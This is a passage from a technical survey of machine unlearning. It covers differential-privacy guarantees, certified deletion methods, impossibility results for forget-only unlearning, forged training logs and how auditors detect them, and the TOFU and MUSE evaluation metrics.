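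The guarantee gets weaker as the forget set grows. As with successive requests, ε becomes kε for k records. At ε = 0.1 per record, deleting 100 records gives ε = 10, so probabilities can differ by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The upper limit for an event with probability 0.001 under retraining is then 22, which is meaningless because no probability can exceed 1. To delete 100 records at a total of ε = 1, the developer would have to train at 0.01 per record, with much more noise.

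When δ is not zero, it grows even faster than ε as the number of records increases. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard rule that converts an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record into a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k records. For 100 records at ε = 0.1, δ grows by a factor of 2.2 million, so a final δ of 10⁻⁵ would require a one-record δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹².

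DP2Unlearning, the method of Al Mahmud and colleagues, tries to avoid deploying a model weakened by this noise. The developer trains a protected base model with differential privacy, keeps it indefinitely, and gives users a copy fine-tuned on the original, unprotected data. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards that copy and fine-tunes the base on the retain set. The forget set then influences the new model only through the protected base, and later training that doesn't use the forget set can't weaken the base's differential privacy guarantee.

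One version trains the base model with DP-SGD. The other replaces noun phrases in the training text with randomly chosen words of similar meaning before normal training. Al Mahmud and colleagues tested both on Phi-1.5B, but DP-SGD was too resource-intensive for them to use on Llama2-7B, so their result for that model comes from word replacement alone.

| | Retraining on the retain set | DP2Unlearning, word replacement |
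|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, time per deletion | 96 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Llama2-7B, utility | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Phi-1.5B, time per deletion | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Phi-1.5B, utility | 0.538 | 0.522 |

Utility combines nine scores on data the model should still know. These results are for ε = 1 and a forget set of 5%. Preparing the Llama2 model took 164 minutes instead of 100, but the time saved on deletions makes up for this by the second deletion.

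In this table, "retraining" covers only the training on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Both models were already pretrained before the experiment, so the privacy guarantee applies to those 4,000 pairs and not to the pretraining data.

The guarantee is also weaker than the stated ε = 1, because the proof carries the base model's ε over to the fine-tuned model without multiplying it by the size of the forget set. A 5% forget set contains 200 question-answer pairs. If ε = 1 holds for one pair, multiplying by the size of the set gives ε = 200 for all of them, which is too weak to be a meaningful guarantee.

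The model may have passed tests of forgetting because the protected base had learned very little. Phi scored 0.42 for overlap with the correct answers after protected training, compared with 0.45 before any training on TOFU. Fine-tuning on all the data then raised the score to nearly 1 in half the usual number of passes, so the base did provide some head start.

### Noisy fine-tuning on the retain set

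Koloskova and colleagues leave the original training alone and add noise only when a request arrives. The developer keeps the trained model and the training data. On a deletion, the developer

1. scales the weights down, if necessary, so that the whole weight vector has length at most C₀;
2. takes T steps of training on the retain set, shortening each gradient to length at most C₁ and adding Gaussian noise to every weight;
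3. continues with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set to recover accuracy.

Write x_t for the weights after t steps, g_t for the gradient, γ for the learning rate and λ for the strength of a pull towards zero. Each noisy step is then

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ·(clip(g_t) + λx_t) + noise.

To see why this works, imagine running the same steps from two starting points, the original model and a model trained without the forget set. After the weights are scaled down, these points are at most 2C₀ apart. Without the pull towards zero, each step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁, since the gradients are short. The noise accumulates over the steps until it hides the gap. For λ = 0, it is enough that the noise on each weight has variance

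σ² = 9·log(1/δ)·(C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The best number of steps is T = C₀/(γC₁). For C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives 200 steps and noise with a standard deviation of about 29. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of about 194. Pulling the weights towards zero further reduces the noise needed. One experiment that combined this pull with a more precise calculation used a standard deviation of only 0.25.

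The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the loss or the original training method, so unlike the results for convex losses, it covers neural networks. The reference is the same noisy procedure started from a model trained on the retain set. This reference never uses the forget set, though it differs from plain retraining.

The networks in the main tests were tiny, with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy, while retraining took 18. To reach 50%, fine-tuning took 23 passes and retraining took 30. The time saved shrinks as the target rises, and 50% is a low score on this dataset.

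It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from what the original model had learned. The noise level depends on C₀, C₁, γ, λ and T, but not on how far apart the two starting models actually are. The theorem therefore applies even if one is the trained model and the other is an untrained network. If the trained model reaches 40% accuracy in 10 passes every time, then at ε = 1 an untrained network put through the same noisy steps must also do so in at least about 37% of runs (1/e).

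The settings of one CIFAR-10 run raise the same doubt. With γ = 0.01 and λ = 50, each noisy step halves the existing weights, so 30 steps shrink the original weights by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy dropped to almost zero during these steps, then overtook retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that useful information survived the noise, but a better-scaled starting point could also explain part of the recovery. Running the procedure from an untrained network would help settle this.

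A more realistic test used ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on public data, and trained only a small three-layer network on top of it. Only the small network needs to be certified, because the frozen ResNet-18 was never trained on the forget set. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the method reached 60% accuracy in 32 passes, only two fewer than retraining. A model trained with DP-SGD never got above 20% within 50 passes, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50. This is strong evidence against relying on differential privacy alone when the forget set is large.

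Scaling this up to a language model would be difficult, and Koloskova and colleagues name the number of parameters as a limitation. The method adds noise to every parameter, so at a fixed σ the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Going from 20,000 parameters to 7 billion makes it about 590 times longer.

### When the forget set is not a random sample

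Another family of methods tries to jump directly from the original model to the retrained one. A Newton step uses the gradient and the second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data to estimate where retraining would end up. The developer then adds noise to cover the error of the estimate. If the estimate is at most Δ away from the retrained weights, a standard deviation of

σ = Δ·√(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

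is enough. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 4.8Δ.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) shows that these certificates become much less useful when the forget set is not a random sample. A Newton step treats the loss as quadratic around the original weights. The error of this approximation can grow with the square of the distance between the original and retrained weights, and the noise must increase with the error bound.

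Random deletions barely change the retrained model, because the remaining data have almost the same distribution as before. Biased deletions can change it a lot, much as 100 deletions shifted the average of the coin flips when everyone who requested deletion held a one. Real requests are usually biased because they come from particular people, countries or publishers.

Guo and Cao deleted images mostly from a few chosen classes, until the KL divergence between the original and remaining training data was about 0.1. Randomly deleting up to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had produced a divergence of only about 0.00002. They then compared an existing Newton method with their own, which takes several short steps and keeps each one within a region where the quadratic approximation should be reliable.

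| Data and network | Gap to retraining, existing method | Gap to retraining, shorter steps |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, three-layer network | 4.18 | 1.37 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 9.28 | 3.15 |
| SVHN house numbers, ResNet-18 | 11.20 | 4.09 |

The gaps are in percentage points of F1, which here equals accuracy. Using the shorter steps took about three times as long. On CIFAR-10, the two methods also had different retrained models as references, which scored 78.43 and 76.79, so part of the improvement may come from the lower reference score.

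The data distribution thus affects the (ε,δ)-unlearning guarantee, even though it isn't part of the definition. The guarantee still covers every forget set, and a certificate with a correct value of Δ remains valid after biased deletions. But that value depends on how much the deletion changes the data. The noise damages the model if the developer calculates Δ from a worst case, but a biased request may invalidate the certificate if Δ is estimated from mild cases. Guo and Cao's method also uses estimates of how sharply the loss curves, so its certificate is only as reliable as those estimates.

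Noisy fine-tuning avoids this particular problem because its noise is large enough for any two starting models whose parameter vectors have length C₀ or less. SISA and the removal of separate experts also avoid it because they use no approximation.

### Full-size language models

None of these studies certifies a deletion from the pretraining data of a full-size language model trained in the ordinary way. FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters, but it was built from separate experts. DP2Unlearning used a 7-billion-parameter model and covered only the small dataset added after pretraining. Abdullah X notes that a developer generally can't provide the exact replay guarantee without suitable logs and checkpoints from the model's training.

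*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) likewise describes sharding as impractical once a model is fully trained, and lists formal guarantees among the field's open problems. Noisy fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that a developer could apply to an existing neural network without bounding the curvature of its loss. But it needs the retain set, and its largest end-to-end test used a network with 20,000 parameters.

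## What a deletion procedure must know, and whether outsiders can check it

Most procedures that match retraining need the retain set, or at least checkpoints or statistics saved during training. A developer may have none of these, perhaps because another company trained the model. The developer then has only the trained model and the forget set, which the person requesting deletion can supply. Researchers call deletion that uses only these two inputs forget-only unlearning. Several methods for language models work roughly this way, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set.

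### Two datasets behind one model

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that for some learning methods no forget-only procedure can match retraining. Suppose a bank labels past payments as ordinary or fraudulent, and its learning algorithm returns the smallest fraudulent amount as a threshold. If the fraudulent payments are €500, €510 and €3,000 in one dataset and €500, €2,000 and €3,000 in another, both datasets give a threshold of €500.

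Now the bank has to delete the €500 payment. Retraining moves the threshold to €510 on one dataset and to €2,000 on the other. But a forget-only procedure receives the same input in both cases, a threshold of €500 and a request to delete a €500 payment. Its output therefore can't depend on which dataset the bank used, and no threshold is close to both €510 and €2,000.

The same thing happens with a median. The numbers −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 have a median of 0, and so do 0, 0, 0, 10, 10. Deleting two zeros from each list changes the medians to −10 and 10. For a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, Radić and colleagues show that a single deletion can put the two retrained models any distance apart. This partly reflects how they measure distance, because the length of the model's weight vector has no upper limit. If only the vector's direction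 counts, the two retrained models in their example are at right angles.

They also have a more general result for any learner that minimises the number of training mistakes over a suitable class of rules, but it requires a very large forget set. For a simple threshold rule, their construction deletes six of eight training examples, and few real requests would remove such a large share of the data.

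### How far from retraining the result must be

The main theorem derives a lower bound on ε from this ambiguity. It uses the Rényi divergence of order α in place of (ε,δ)-unlearning, and the proof is short when α = 2.

The example uses 1,000 datasets that all contain the €500 payment. The next-smallest fraudulent payment is €510 in the first, €520 in the second, and so on up to €10,500. The deletion procedure must also be useful. If the developer gives it a retrained threshold and an empty request, it must return a threshold within €4 of that one at least 99% of the time, so the allowed failure probability u is 0.01. Without this condition, a procedure that ignored its input would pass.

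1. Draw a band of €4 on either side of each of the 1,000 retrained thresholds. The bands don't overlap.
2. For each dataset, the reference (retraining followed by an empty request) lands in that dataset's own band with probability at least 0.99.
3. If the divergence is at most ε, then for any event, the square of its probability under the reference is at most e^ε times its probability under the deletion procedure. The procedure must therefore land in each band with probability at least 0.99² · e^(−ε).
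4. The procedure has the same output distribution for all 1,000 datasets, and its probabilities for separate bands can't add up to more than 1. So 1,000 · 0.99² · e^(−ε) ≤ 1, which gives

ε ≥ ln 1,000 + 2 ln 0.99 ≈ 6.9.

For at least one of the datasets, then, the procedure lands in the correct band at most 0.1% of the time, while the reference does at least 99% of the time. The (ε,δ) definition gives almost the same figure, because when δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9.

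Two datasets are enough to show that ε must be at least 3.2. The procedure must miss one of the two bands at least half the time, while the reference misses that band at most 1% of the time, so 0.5² ≤ e^ε · 0.01.

Training a neural network is random, so two datasets are unlikely to give exactly the same distribution over trained models. The theorem also has a version for distributions that are close but not identical. If their divergence is 1, the bound for 1,000 datasets falls from 6.9 to 2.9. Differentially private training avoids the problem for small deletion requests because the model needs no deletion step for them.

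### How much the model must remember

Forget-only deletion would be easy if the model stored its whole training set. Radić and colleagues therefore ask how much a model has to store, and measure this by mutual information, the number of bits of information the model contains about its training set.

Suppose the bank has n payments drawn from N possible amounts (in the theorem above, N counted datasets). For a specially constructed family of datasets, the ordinary threshold carries log(N/n) bits. To support up to m deletions, where m is at most half of n, the model needs Ω(m log(N/n)) bits, meaning at least a constant times m log(N/n). It needs this many because one deletion can expose the second-smallest fraudulent payment, two can expose the third, and so on, and the model must store information about all of them.

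With n = 1,000 and N = 1,024,000, the ordinary threshold carries 10 bits. Supporting 100 deletions takes about 970 bits at α = 2 and ε = 1, if an empty request changes the model at most once in 10,000 runs. A threshold chosen from about a million possible values can hold only about 20 bits, so the bank would have to store the rest elsewhere, even if it never deployed that part.

Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, gives an even sharper contrast. Suppose each example belongs to one category and has a label of +1 or −1. The fitted coefficient for a category is

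(sum of its labels) / (number of its examples + λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If every category has equally many labels of each sign, all the coefficients are zero and the model carries no information about how many examples each category had. But with λ = 1, deleting one +1 label changes the coefficient to −1/2 in a category of two examples and to −1/6 in a category of six. For a family of datasets with 8,000 examples, the bound is up to 1,585 bits, less an allowance for approximation, even if the bank only ever deletes one example.

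These learners are simple, and the paper doesn't prove the result for language models. Radić and colleagues leave modern architectures to future work. A large language model memorises a good deal of its training data, and the paper leaves open whether a deletion procedure could use that. The bounds are also worst cases, since the guarantee has to hold for every dataset and every request. A forget-only method may do well on a mild request or when training is stable, and it may meet a weaker standard, such as no longer producing the text. But a developer can't assume that one method will match retraining for every learner.

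### Substitute data

In the ridge example, the developer lacks only the number of examples in each category, which determines the curvature of the loss. Other data from a similar source might provide a good estimate. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a certified procedure for classifiers.

The procedure takes a Newton step and then adds Gaussian noise. The step needs the gradient and curvature of the loss on the retain set. The developer can compute the gradient from the forget set, because the gradients over all the training data add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss. To estimate the curvature, the developer computes the matrix of second derivatives on a substitute dataset and subtracts the forget set's contribution.

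The noise has to grow with the distance between the source distribution and the substitute distribution. If the two datasets both have n examples and the request covers m, the weights after the Newton step are at most

Δ = 2cLm²/(a³n²) + 2bmn · G · TV/(an − bm)²

from the retrained weights. TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and G is the length of the forget set's average gradient. The curvature of the loss lies between a and b, its slope is at most L, and c limits how fast the curvature changes.

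With n = 100,000, m = 1,000, a = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the other constants set to 1, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 0.97 if the distributions are identical, 2.2 if TV is 0.1, and 7.0 if TV is 0.5. A developer who estimates TV at 0.1 when it is 0.2 adds about a third less noise than the bound requires, so the certificate no longer holds as stated.

So the guarantee now depends on a distance between data distributions, but the developer has no samples from the source except the forget set. Basaran and colleagues estimate the distance using the trained model and the substitute data, and acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee.

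The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks or the bank's threshold rule. Two payment datasets that differ in one record out of a million have a tiny total variation distance, but they could still need very different thresholds after the same deletion.

### Why a training record does not prove deletion

Even if the developer has the retain set and says it has retrained, the person who requested deletion can't tell from the weights whether it did. If two customers each had a fraudulent payment of €500 and one asks for deletion, retraining without that customer's data gives the same €500 threshold as doing nothing.

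The developer could offer a training log as evidence. The log lists the model's weights at successive steps, the batch of examples used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier reruns a step from the logged weights and batch, then checks that the result is within some tolerance of the next logged weights. If every step passes and no batch contains examples from the forget set, the developer appears to have trained the model without them.

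*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a developer could forge this evidence. The developer keeps the old model and its log, but replaces each logged batch that contains a deleted example with a batch of other examples that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way. The logged weights stay the same, and the new log contains none of the deleted examples.

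This can work because each training step uses the average gradient of its batch. If the gradients of individual examples have total variance v, then by Chebyshev's inequality the average over b random examples differs from its mean by at least t with probability at most v/(bt²). With v = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this bound is 1%. Two random batches of this size therefore give averages within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time, and larger batches bring them closer.

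Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small image network, using the MNIST handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the deleted example and kept the one that best reproduced the logged step. With batches of 1,000, the weights after the forged step typically differed from the logged weights by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

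Forging doesn't always take less computation than retraining. MNIST has 60 batches of 1,000 images, so retraining takes 60 gradient calculations per pass through the data. A forger who tries 100 candidate batches to hide one image needs 100 per pass. But a corpus of a billion documents has a million batches of that size, so forging one example would take a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

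Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. A developer can't prove it by showing a set of weights, or a sequence of them, because training with or without the deleted data could have produced the same weights. Outsiders can instead audit the claim that the developer ran a particular procedure designed for inspection.

This is a strong objection to any definition that compares one set of weights with another. It is weaker against (ε,δ)-unlearning, which compares the distributions over models that two specified procedures return. A theorem about those procedures still holds even if forging is possible, but nobody can tell from one finished model that the developer ran them. For a method that adds noise, a verifier would even need evidence that the developer drew the noise at random rather than choosing a convenient value.

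Other papers respond by changing the criterion for unlearning. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical independence condition that a verifier can test without a retrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues use forging to argue for guarantees on outputs.

### How hard forging is in practice

An error of 10⁻⁶ has to be judged against the error of an honest log. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Machine-learning software often chooses a new order on each run to suit the hardware. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these honest errors for four networks with up to 5.7 million parameters, including a small transformer trained on film reviews. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the largest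 error was about 10⁻⁶ across all four networks and about 10⁻⁸ for LeNet on MNIST.

They then ran the published forging attacks on the same kinds of log:

| What the forger replaces | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Every example in a batch, 32-bit or 16-bit (float16) arithmetic | At least 10,000 times larger |
| Every example in a batch, bfloat16 (a coarser 16-bit format) | About 100 times larger |
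| One example in a large batch | From about the same size to nearly 100,000 times larger |

The last row is the most relevant to a small deletion request. The error depends on how well the model already predicts the example. Late in training, a well-learned example contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and the forger can easily find a substitute. Early in training, it contributes much more, so a substitute is harder to find. An example normally appears once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to find substitutes early in training as well as late. Suliman and colleagues conclude that a verifier who knows the size of the honest errors can detect the existing attacks.

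The tolerance is hard to choose. A verifier who recomputes a LeNet log on the same type of graphics processor that produced it will see errors of about 10⁻⁸. If an honest developer used a different type, the error can reach 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject that developer, but 10⁻⁶ is about the size of the errors that Thudi and colleagues achieved with large batches.

Baluta and colleagues, whose position Suliman and colleagues discuss, would accept no error at all. That is feasible if the verifier has the original hardware, software and random seeds. Under those conditions, Suliman and colleagues got an error of exactly zero once they fixed the order of the calculations. Many outside verifiers won't have the same hardware.

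Suliman and colleagues prove that a forger cannot reach zero error for a fully connected network and a batch of one labelled example, because no two different examples give the same gradient. For larger batches, they show that infinitely many different batches can give the same gradient if the network's first layer is narrow enough. But most of these batches contain invalid images, with pixel values outside the permitted range or between the permitted steps. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a valid batch, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

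*The Measure of Deception* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. The data points that exactly reproduce a given gradient form a set of measure zero, so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely not reproduce it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a forger searches for such points deliberately and real data take only finitely many values.

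Web text also contains exact duplicates, which images of digits mostly lack. If another site has reprinted the newspaper's article word for word, the developer can replace the article with the reprint in the log without any error. A verifier could still catch this by counting how often each document appears in the log, because the reprint would now appear twice in every pass.

### What an auditor or a cryptographic record could add

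A trusted auditor could inspect the training run. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator might do this on users' behalf, because checking a training run would take more resources than an ordinary user has. Alkhatib and colleagues accept that trusted third parties could authenticate evidence about training but object to the added complexity.

Even a regulator would need about as much computation to recompute every step as it took to train the model. Checking a random sample of steps takes less computation but easily misses a small forgery. If the log covers one pass through the data and the newspaper's ten articles were in ten different batches, an auditor who rechecks 1% of the steps has about a 10% chance of checking any of the ten that used the articles. An auditor who also has the original log can go straight to those steps.

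Cryptography could make the check less work for outsiders while keeping the data private. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) presents a framework for unlearning that uses such proofs and is designed to resist forgery. Its broad definition of forgery allows the replacement batch to differ in size from the original.

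Thudi and colleagues point out that a proof of correct computation isn't enough on its own, because the developer could first find a forged batch, then run the training step on it and truthfully prove that it did. A rule against altering logs doesn't help either, because the developer can write a new log that contains the forged steps. Thudi and colleagues think the proof would also need controls on where the data came from, and they leave the design of those controls to future work.

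The auditor could choose the random seed after the deletion request arrives. The seed would fix the new model's starting weights and the order of the batches, so the developer couldn't reuse the old weights or pick convenient replacements. The developer would also have to commit to the retain set in advance, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and show that the model it deploys is the one the auditor checked. This would force the developer to do the retraining that forging was meant to avoid. Someone would still have to check that the committed data don't contain the newspaper's articles under another name or with a few words changed.

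## Tests that compare the unlearned model with a retrained one

Researchers usually evaluate unlearning in language models by asking the unlearned model and a retrained one the same questions and comparing the answers or their probabilities, ignoring the training process. Because retraining from scratch takes so much compute, they usually build benchmarks by fine-tuning two copies of a finished language model, one on a small collection of texts and the other on the same collection without the forget set. They then apply an unlearning method to the first copy and use the second as the reference.

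A rare leak from the forget set barely changes the distance between the output distributions of the unlearned and retrained models, so measuring that distance would reveal little about the forget set. Benchmarks instead use a few statistics computed on questions and texts from the forget set. Block and colleagues, who concede that nobody can compute the two errors in their theory for a language model, describe such tests as stand-ins for them.

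### TOFU's truth ratio and forget quality

Al Mahmud and colleagues used the TOFU benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which covers 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each author. Because the authors are invented, a model can only learn about them from the fine-tuning data. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which gives 40, 200 or 400 questions.

One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer with the same wording says romance. The truth ratio compares how probable the model finds the two kinds of answer:

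R = (average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length).

The average covers five wrong answers. The exponents correct for each answer's length in tokens. The right answer is a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have raised the probability of the exact original wording. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one gets 0.8, R is 0.25, and the right answer is clearly more probable under the model. A model with no information about Carmen Montenegro should have an R closer to 1.

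Each model has one truth ratio per forget question. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections. Let F_U(x) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most x, and F_R(x) the same share for the retrained model. The test statistic is the largest gap between them,

D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|.

With n questions per model, the formula that Maini and colleagues use gives a p-value of about 2e^(−nD²). This is roughly how often a gap of at least D would arise by chance if both collections came from the same distribution. TOFU's forget quality is this p-value, and a high value counts as good unlearning. Some papers report its base-10 logarithm instead.

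In the 2024 experiments, none of four simple methods reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. Several did on the 5% set, but the resulting models had lost much of their usefulness. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the measure is still in use. *Replay What Matters* (2026), a paper on unlearning by reinforcement learning, defines forget quality the same way, as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on truth ratios.

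### A high p-value is not equivalence

The test assumes that the two collections have the same distribution and measures the evidence against that assumption. A high p-value means there is little evidence against it, which can happen because the models are alike or because the test used too few questions.

| Forget set | Questions per model | Smallest gap with p below 0.05 | p-value for a gap of 0.20 | p-value of a model that never saw any TOFU data |
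|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.165 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0975 | 0.0000002 | 0.003 |

The third and fourth columns are calculated from the formula. With n questions per model, the gap can only change in steps of 1/n, which is 0.025 for 40 questions. A gap of 0.20 looks like successful forgetting with 40 questions but clear failure with 400.

Suppose the retrained model has a truth ratio below 0.5 on 4 of 40 questions, and the unlearned model does on 16. If the two curves are furthest apart at 0.5, D is 0.30 and the p-value is about 0.055. The unlearned model passes at the 5% level, though it clearly favours the right answer on 12 more questions than the retrained model.

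The last column comes from a check by Maini and colleagues, who compared the original Llama-2-7B, before any fine-tuning, with models retrained on each retain set. They concluded that the test can't distinguish these models, but two of the three p-values are below 0.05. If the test used every forget question, the formula implies gaps of about 0.25, 0.15 and 0.13 for the three rows, so the comparison with the largest gap has the highest p-value.

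A low p-value doesn't indicate what went wrong either. On the 1% forget set, a model fine-tuned on all the data and a model with random weights both have a p-value of 0.0005, even though only the first was trained on the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that writes gibberish can get a high p-value, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. They therefore report forget quality alongside model utility, which covers retained authors, real authors and general facts.

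To support a claim of equivalence, the developer needs an upper limit on the true gap. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality provides one by limiting how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one. If the observed gap is zero, the true gap is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.47 for 40 questions and 0.15 for 400. Lowering the limit to 0.05 takes about 3,500 questions.

These calculations treat the questions as independent draws from a larger population. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so its 400 questions carry less information than 400 unrelated ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov formula also assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other, which makes the two curves more similar and high p-values more common than they would be with independent samples.

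### The choice of answers and formula

Forget quality also depends on details that evaluators rarely report with the score. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality changes a lot when the evaluator replaces the paraphrased answers with the original ones. An unlearning method usually trains against the original wording, so it may make that wording less likely while leaving a paraphrase likely.

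The name "truth ratio" refers to several formulas. Maini and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of the wrong answers' probabilities, while *Replay What Matters* takes their geometric mean. For two wrong answers with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.25 and the geometric mean is 0.07. The OpenUnlearning software divides the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, so in this version a higher value means more knowledge.

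### MUSE and membership inference

TOFU's short answers about invented people are unlike the newspaper's ten articles. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from longer texts. One half uses BBC news articles published after August 2023, divided at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. In the other half, the model must forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it learned from a fan encyclopaedia about them.

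MUSE has six criteria. Three concern the person who requested deletion:

- VerbMem gives the model the start of a forgotten text and measures how closely its continuation matches the original.
- KnowMem asks questions about the forgotten texts and measures how closely the answers match the right ones.
- PrivLeak measures whether someone could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten texts.

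The other three cover what the developer wants: a model that still performs well on the retain set, and a method that can handle large forget sets and long series of requests. In the original tests of eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters, most methods reduced verbatim copying and knowledge of the forget set to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage.

PrivLeak uses membership inference, a test for whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Models usually give higher probabilities to texts they have trained on. MUSE uses a version called Min-K% Prob, which measures only the least likely tokens in each text, because a text the model has trained on contains few tokens with very low probabilities.

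The evaluator runs this test on forgotten texts and on held-out texts that neither model has seen. Let AUC be the probability that a random forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out text. (This direction fits the signs that Shi and colleagues give for the results.) Then

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model,

usually as a percentage. The retrained model has seen neither group, so its AUC should be about 0.5. A negative PrivLeak means that the forgotten texts still look too familiar. A positive one means that the model finds them stranger than texts it has never seen, which also reveals that someone tampered with them.

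*GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 on the news articles for its unlearning method, which needs no gradient training. Two older methods, NPO and GradDiff, score above 100. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, a score above 100 is possible only if the retrained model's AUC is below 0.5. An AUC that low can occur by chance or because the forgotten and held-out texts differ in a way unrelated to training.

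A serious leak is possible even when PrivLeak is near zero. Suppose half the forgotten articles have higher familiarity scores than every held-out article, and the other half have lower scores than every held-out article. The unlearned model's AUC is then 0.5, so PrivLeak is zero if the retrained model's AUC is also 0.5. Yet anyone could identify every forgotten article by looking for extreme familiarity scores.

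Chance also affects these scores. With 100 forgotten and 100 held-out texts, an AUC near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.08, or 16 points of PrivLeak, so a PrivLeak of −3.80 couldn't be distinguished from zero. *EvoMU* (2026) likewise notes that Min-K% Prob can be sensitive to how the evaluator splits the data and can vary widely between random samples.

Membership inference is also the usual test for image classifiers. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) argue in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* that making a model worse on forgotten images isn't the same as making it behave as if it had never seen them. Their method trains the classifier to treat forgotten images like unseen ones. The target for each batch of forgotten images is the original model's average prediction on unseen images from the same classes.

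This brings membership inference results close to those of retraining, but Mirlach and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee of equivalence. The target is the same for every image in a batch, whereas a retrained classifier would be more confident about a typical cat than about an odd-looking one. A test based on overall scores could miss such differences.

### How well the metrics detect knowledge

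Dozens of unlearning metrics now exist, and they often disagree. To compare them, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (*OpenUnlearning*, 2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in one software framework. They also released more than 450 models and used them to check 12 metrics on a version of TOFU with 400 forget questions. All the models in this check were 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

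The first check is faithfulness. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget facts in various formats and 30 others on similar data without those facts. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it gives a random model from the first group a higher knowledge score than a random model from the second. Random scores would give a faithfulness of 0.5.

The other two checks concern robustness. In the quantization check, the evaluator stores the unlearned model's weights with only 4 bits each. This adds no knowledge, so the measured knowledge shouldn't rise. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the metric scores 0.5 for that model. In the relearning check, the unlearned and retrained models both train again on the forget set. If the retrained model's measured knowledge rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the metric scores 0.4. The unlearned model's larger rise suggests that it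 still had some of the knowledge before relearning, even though the metric had not detected it.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how much of an answer the model must see before it completes the rest) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
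| Membership inference, Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

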